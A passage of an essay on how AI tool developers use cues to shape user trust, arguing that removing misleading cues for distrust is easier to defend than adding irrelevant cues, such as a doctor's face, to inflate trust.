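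But she is then in the same position as the freelancer with the tax assistant. If the developer switched to a model that was right 60% of the time and kept the design, she would keep acting on every answer and lose $200 per 100 answers. Regular test results would have protected her, if she read and believed them. So the argument for using an irrelevant cue is strongest where good evidence exists but the user can't get it or isn't persuaded by it. Even then, she depends on the developer to withdraw the cue when the system gets worse, which would reduce its sales.

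Removing a bad reason for distrust is easier to defend than adding a bad reason for trust. If patients ignore an accurate tool because its text is cramped and full of spelling mistakes, correcting the text removes a misleading cue, and the developer can openly explain the change. A developer that gave the tool a doctor's face to make patients believe it could hardly tell them why without losing their trust.
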